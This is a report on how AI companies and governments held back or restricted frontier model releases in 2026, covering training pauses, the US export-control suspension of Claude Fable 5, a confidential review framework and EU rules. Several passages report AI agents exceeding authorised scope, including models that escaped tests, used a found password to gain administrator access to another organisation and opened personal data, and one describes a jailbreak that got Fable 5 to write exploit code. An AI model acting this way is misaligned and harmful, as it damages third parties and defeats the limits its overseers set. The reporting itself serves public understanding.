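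The pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial, error and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the main pause lasted two weeks and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI confirmed its highest danger rating, "Critical", on 1 September and began launching Astra two days later. The rating changed the terms of the release. Selected organisations got access first, paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

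OpenAI had planned a public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but had shelved it by 28 September. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

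About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz listed it among that week's launches on 19 November, and in late October he was already expecting it. The number suggests a later version from the same line. It is unclear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or trained GPT-6.2 separately, so the release alone doesn't show that the company fixed the original fault. Customers got a new Astra a few weeks later than planned.

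### Restrictions at Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to a restricted group, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Argon was still in its evaluation period four weeks later. He doubted that it could match Claude Opus 5.5, because he thought Google would have loudly said so. Google meanwhile released other Gemini 4 models, including Neon on 18 November. The restricted access is only weak evidence that Google held Argon back for safety, because companies also limit first access to find faults or manage demand.

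Meta gave a clearer reason for holding back a model but was vaguer about everything else. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a badly configured security test. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He was using the delay as evidence that companies can police themselves, which gave him no reason to provide details that others could check.

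### Anthropic's pauses and the measures of November 2026

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

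On 30 November, Amodei announced further measures in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

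Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, with no fixed end date, until it improves its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, though some news coverage confused it with the other measures.

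Claude Fable 5.2 stayed on sale during the pause, which covers unreleased models. Anthropic had released it on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently" paused releases, so the pause may have begun before or after that launch. Either way, customers kept the strongest model Anthropic had offered them, but the company gave up the chance to replace it.

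Under the last measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. The wait would give researchers some time to study a new model before it influenced the next one. METR had reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI itself.

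Two weeks is a short time to study a system that its makers do not fully understand. Amodei called the two-week rule an experiment, and he wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei did not say who would check the two weeks. An evaluator embedded in the company could check them if Anthropic agreed.

Anthropic planned to move well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring during the delay, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* also reports restricted computing environments for the most sensitive weights and more than 18,000 security problems that staff had found and fixed in internal systems. This work makes the delay more believable, because engineers repairing security flaws are not building the next model.

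| Hold in 2026 | Who decided | Stated reason | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview: selected organisations only | Anthropic | The model could find and exploit software flaws | February to June, public from April | Stronger cyber safeguards and the release of Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra: training and internal work paused | OpenAI | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | Two weeks for most training; largest run held until 28 August | Tighter controls, then a limited launch on 3 September |
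| Unreleased Claude models: some training paused | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks in summer | Unclear; staff had to meet security criteria before returning to normal work |
| Muse: launch delayed | Meta | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra: October release shelved | OpenAI | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Never released; about seven weeks to its successor | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place in November |
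| Gemini 4 Argon: restricted access at first | Google | Unclear | At least four weeks | Unclear |
| Next Claude model: pretraining delayed | Anthropic | Theft of weights; alignment | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |
| New frontier Claude models: general release paused | Anthropic | Misuse classifiers not good enough | No end date | Still in force on 30 November |

### Do the stated reasons explain the holds?

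The companies had good evidence that their models could do damage. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that four models had left their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, given an impossible task, kept trying until it found a stored password, which it used to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error had left the test connected to the internet, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

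In the incidents Anthropic disclosed over the summer, the company had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weaker evidence about the versions customers use. But they help explain why a company might stop training or testing until it could contain its agents. They also make OpenAI's stated reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra more believable, because OpenAI had already seen what agents can do when they exceed their instructions.

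Large models are expensive to run, so a company without enough chips might restrict a launch and call it a safety measure. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and that the company listed failure to secure enough computing power as a major risk. A shortage may therefore have made it easier to hold back Mythos in the spring. But it does not explain why Anthropic chose partners for their work on cyber defence instead of charging more. By September the company was cutting its Opus prices by 20%, which would be odd if it could not meet demand. A shortage also does not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, since it released another Astra within weeks.

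Fear of lawsuits is harder to separate from concern about safety. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the owner has an obvious complaint, so a lawyer and a safety researcher might both advise against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Liability is a weaker reason to delay a model that does not yet exist. It would also make a company more careful about harms someone could hold it responsible for than about risks spread across the whole industry.

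Staff pressure had some effect, though perhaps not through the open letter that got the most attention. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier" (The AI Daily Brief collected the coverage). They asked the US government to help pace AI development as part of a global effort, and did not ask their employers to stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which suggests they did not feel threatened by it. The letter helped make "pacing" a respectable word inside the industry. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of direct influence, because in those cases employees raised concerns about a particular model and the company delayed or dropped it. Executives have reason to listen to staff, who are hard to replace and know what the tests found.

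Critics most often explain the November announcement as publicity. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic, takes its title from an entrepreneur's description of the proposals behind the announcement. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to the business and described it as protection against theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property. Five weeks later, after Anthropic had gone public, Amodei presented what seems to be the same delay as an example for the industry and added alignment to the reasons. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any proof of the new one.

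This objection casts more doubt on how Anthropic told the story than on whether the delay happened. Even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Publicity also doesn't explain all the other cases. OpenAI gained little when a newspaper revealed that it had dropped a product weeks before launch, and Google did not volunteer its incidents. Anthropic did benefit from looking responsible in November, but it could have delayed the model for good reasons and still chosen a flattering moment to announce the delay.

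### What waiting costs

A frontier model earns most of its money while it is new. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of those six months. It costs the company less than a quarter of the model's earnings, because the old model keeps selling and the new one still arrives. But a rival may launch first, and many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could switch.

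Rivals are close enough to make this a real danger. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four months. In mid-November, Zvi put Google's Neon one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2 on one widely used index. All three had come out that month.

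Anthropic said in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors, and that pauses in training could delay revenue. Growth had already slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. By his reading, the company's main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and it warned that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Even a 14-day wait therefore has a commercial cost for Anthropic, and the November measures went a little further than investors had reason to expect.

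Commercial pressure had also been visible in September. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A week later, sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter Astra's momentum (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic's Dianne Penn defended the company's position as "pacing, not pausing". A company can consistently want slower progress while selling the models it has, but the call for restraint did not stop Anthropic from answering a competitor.

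Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the November delay, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors could not easily have reversed the decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the people it affects. Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through its share price and the cost of raising money. The company will need a lot of money because it has committed at least $417 billion to chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

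## Can the US government stop a release?

The US government can stop a release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch. Congress has not given any agency the job of approving AI models, so the government has relied on a law written to control exports and on voluntary agreements that companies have good reason to accept.

### Executive Order 14409

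President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 came out. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do and cannot by itself impose new duties on private companies. This one deals mainly with cybersecurity. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

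Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. The Treasury shares the work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks.

The agencies must first develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for advanced cyber abilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes each designation after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model has crossed the threshold without learning what the threshold is. Designation depends only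 on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, this period comes before even a restricted release, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days. Trump called off an initial signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

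Under the order, the developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing itself, and officials may favour different organisations. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The final clause of Section 3 states only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. An agency that could require a licence under another law could therefore still do so, and a company could not use the order to challenge it. The Commerce Department imposed such a requirement ten days later.

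### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

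Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration claimed that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

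On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed an individual licence before exporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026) quotes the passage. *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (PYMNTS) reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges.

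This restriction on foreigners became a worldwide halt because of how export law defines an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so sharing it with a French engineer in San Francisco requires a licence, just as sending it to a customer in Paris does. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

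The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Internal deployment is usually the only kind of release a company controls alone, but export law gave the government power over that too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. If companies build these controls, a similar order might cut off foreign users without affecting Americans. It would also be easier to issue, because fewer voters would notice.

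Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave Congress a slightly fuller answer in July. A congresswoman asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

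Anthropic disputed the risk. It said several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said every model it tested could write the code that exploited the one flaw, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for other researchers to check if they have the Amazon report. The government gave no technical details in its letter. On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's. However, officials may have seen something else, or worried about what a better jailbreak of the same model would reveal.

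On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his reasons. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions. The members asked:

- what evidence the department had that foreign military intelligence might use the models;
- whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability;
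- whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act;
- what Anthropic had to do to restore access, and who would decide.

They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice that Congress requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that it had not needed an interagency review. Lutnick had sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications to BIS, but they do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore impose the licence requirement with agreement from fewer departments than it would need to grant a licence.

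Lutnick first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, when he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked. That makes sense if the government was worried about who had access, because it knew the name of every organisation using Mythos, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

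The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after almost 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group inside the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

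Anthropic also made promises. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described. Anthropic's own list was longer:

- government access to major new models and their safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
- quick warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
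- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
- work on a voluntary safety standard for the whole industry.

Some of these promises continued work Anthropic already did, and the rest went further. If Anthropic was right that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, the new classifier made little difference to public safety, and the government probably gained more from the promises. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement less than a month earlier.

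### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI began a restricted release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return. A small group of customers received the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two cheaper versions. OpenAI had shown the government the models and its plans beforehand, and it limited the launch at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

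Customers needed government clearance before they could use OpenAI's model. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. OpenAI expected the list of approved customers to grow the following week and general release to follow within weeks. According to The Next Web (2026), this was the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

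OpenAI's own rules did not require this. The company had judged Sol to be below its "Critical" cyber threshold because the model found flaws in two web browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still wanted a phased release, since tests cannot cover every way people might use a model. But it objected to letting the government approve customers as a "long-term default", saying this kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. It accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a wider release.

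No law compelled OpenAI to agree, and the company described the arrangement as voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down its main rival's best models. Kessler confirmed the connection in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. A voluntary review is hard to decline when the official who controls exports gives that kind of warning.

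OpenAI lost less than Anthropic did, because its limited launch made customers wait for a new product, while Anthropic's customers lost one they had already started using. A developer that expects the government to intervene anyway will prefer to settle the matter before launch. This gives officials influence over release dates even without sending a letter.

### The confidential framework

Both interventions took place before the review process in Trump's order existed. The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to people familiar with the plans quoted in Semafor's *White House silent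 on public release of its AI framework*.

The framework was still confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". If a company stays silent about its next model, customers will not know whether the company skipped the review, passed it easily or agreed to changes.

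Secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that attended the briefing. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the text. Without it, a small developer has to decide whether to join a review without knowing what the review involves. The practical harm may be limited for now, because the vetting was to cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *View*. The harm would grow if smaller developers' models reached the threshold.

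Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with some exceptions. It then sued over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as reported in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the government released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

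The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to a few categories, including the framework itself, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It refused despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office's index of the withheld records lists the framework's title as "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date as 31 July and its length as seven pages.

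The government claimed three exemptions for those seven pages, covering classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations or legal advice. It also said it could not release any part of the records separately. That is hard to accept, because officials had already explained the document to several companies. A classified test score might need protection, but a page describing how a developer applies for a review would not help an attacker. As of 6 November, the government had not published the framework.

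### Who does the testing

When Congress asked who had assessed the risk from Fable 5, Kessler pointed to CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. Companies let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements. By June, Anthropic had been working with US government partners on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years.

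The centre is small for this job. In November, the Associated Press reported that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. METR raised commitments worth about seven times the centre's annual funding in six months. The article, reposted by Head Topics as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, also describes considerable turnover. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

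It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. Some critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

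The government's testing centre is too small to test frontier models without help, and Anthropic has promised the government computing power and staff time. But outsiders have less reason to trust the centre's conclusions if it depends on the companies it tests, answers informally to the White House and publishes nothing. Its credibility matters more now that the Commerce Department has shown it will withdraw a product based on the government's assessments.

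### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, the government turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). They promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* adds that the companies would try to keep their AI tools from breaking into technical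 systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The reported terms do not require a company to hold back a model that an auditor criticises. They could still affect a release, because a board that has been told of a danger in a written audit will find it harder to claim later that it did not know.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

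The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That period ends in the first half of February 2027, whether it is counted from the announcement or from the first meeting in mid-October. At that meeting, members asked the president's council of science advisers to examine risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology, and the control of AI models. Those topics are broader than the review under Executive Order 14409, which covers only cyber abilities.

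Kupor suggested to CNBC in October that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check their work and take enforcement action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He opposed a general slowdown, which he thought rival countries would ignore. His plan would give the Accord some of the force it lacks, but it would need a legal basis that the signatures alone do not provide.

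Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. The White House issued a statement afterwards, and Reuters reported its terms in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways |
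| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the Accord |

According to the White House, the companies agreed to hire auditors but would only "aim" to have the committee meet. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish the findings, so a company could meet every date without the public learning more about whether its models are safe to release.

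### What is voluntary and what is compulsory

The government's announcements use the word "voluntary" for arrangements that differ a good deal in how easily a company can refuse them.

| Measure | Legal status | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | No penalty in the order, but BIS has mentioned its export powers |
| Government-approved customers, as for GPT-5.6 | Voluntary | The same; also delay and official displeasure |
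| Licence requirement under an "is informed" letter | Compulsory | Criminal charges |
| Testing by CAISSI | Voluntary | No direct penalty; a refusal may make officials suspicious |
| Anthropic's promises of June 2026 | Voluntary, but made while the government was blocking its models | New export controls if the government sees a risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Public criticism and loss of goodwill |
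| Recommendations of the Super Intelligence Force | Advice to the government | No risk unless the president or Congress acts on them |

Only the licence requirement legally binds a company. The strength of the other forms of pressure depends on how seriously a company takes what officials might do next. A developer with few foreign users and no government contracts might feel free to refuse, but a company that sells to agencies, employs foreign researchers and plans a global launch has far more to lose. State laws also impose some duties on developers, regardless of what they agree with the federal government.

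Even the compulsory power has limits. Anthropic could comply within hours because it hosted Fable 5 on computers it controlled or rented, but it could not have recalled an open-weight model. The Commerce Department also cannot order a Chinese company to withdraw an open-weight model that Americans have already downloaded. If several foreign models have the same dangerous ability, attackers can still use those models after the government stops an American release, while the American model's users lose access to it.

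### How much discretion should officials have?

The best argument for letting officials act without detailed rules is speed. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people within days of its launch. If Amazon's technique had enabled serious attacks, even a few weeks of consultation would have been too slow. Congress and the agencies also know too little about frontier models to write a good rule for every danger in advance. A power that officials can use quickly and then withdraw is useful when the evidence is new, and the government withdrew this one in less than three weeks.

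Secrecy has a similar justification. The Semafor column argues that the reviews give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, which it may want to use as well as defend against. Publishing the exact benchmark would reveal to foreign governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and might help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. The columnist thinks critics overestimate what the government is hiding, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

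These arguments support keeping the tests secret, but not keeping the rules secret. The government could publish who should submit a model, how long a decision takes, who makes it and what a developer can do if it disagrees. None of this would reveal a software flaw. Officials could also act quickly in an emergency and give their reasons afterwards, in a closed session of Congress if necessary. The four House members offered Lutnick that option in their letter.

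Without a published standard, other developers cannot learn much from the Fable 5 case about whether their own models could face a similar order. They know that the government objected to a jailbreak Anthropic considered minor, and that every model has some jailbreaks. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. That did not happen, so the government either used a different standard for other companies or had a further reason for acting against Anthropic, and other developers cannot tell which.

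Critics also worry about favouritism. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power, as Roytburg and Nolan report. Officials who approve customers one at a time can help one security firm and hold back its competitor, or punish a developer for its politics. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration before the suspension, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, which made the motive harder to judge. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic, though OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. Published criteria would also protect the government, since it could use them to show that it had treated both companies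 alike.

A developer that thinks the government has treated it unfairly has few options. It can apply for a licence from the department that imposed the requirement, or negotiate, as Anthropic did. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. Companies can still sue on the grounds that an order goes beyond what the law allows or violates the Constitution, but a lawsuit takes much longer than 19 days. Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from its newest models, so it had a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win.

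The most likely constitutional argument against blocking a release concerns free speech. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The precedent is weak because the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A developer publishing model weights could make a similar argument. The argument would be harder to make for a company like Anthropic, which sells access to a service and keeps the weights private. Its customers might argue that the government had cut off a source of information, but officials could reply that they were controlling a tool that finds ways to break into computers.

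In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to the method the government used. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security, and he defended the existing tools. Some lawmakers want formal rules, and others propose requiring approval for every frontier model.

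Congress may soon force disclosure of some of the records. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House. From January, the chairs will be able to subpoena the framework and the evidence behind the Fable 5 order, although the administration could fight the subpoenas in court.

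## What does the law require before release?

Most laws on frontier models require a developer to assess its model and disclose what it found, but let the developer decide whether to release it. The main exception is China, where a company must pass a government security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. The European Union (EU) requires no advance permission, though since August 2026 its regulator has been able to block or withdraw a model. California and New York rely on published documents and on fines for breaking the rules. The United Kingdom has no law written for frontier models.

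Developers can read these rules before a launch and work out what they must do, but Anthropic could not do this with the export order that shut down Fable 5.

### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member countries. Its strictest duties for model developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could do large-scale harm across the EU. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less computing power as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists.

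A developer can count calculations before it knows what the finished model can do, so it learns early that the Act will apply. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, because distillation can give a model some of a stronger model's abilities with much less computing. The Commission would then have to notice such a model and designate it.

The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, even if their weights are published.

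### What a developer must do before an EU launch

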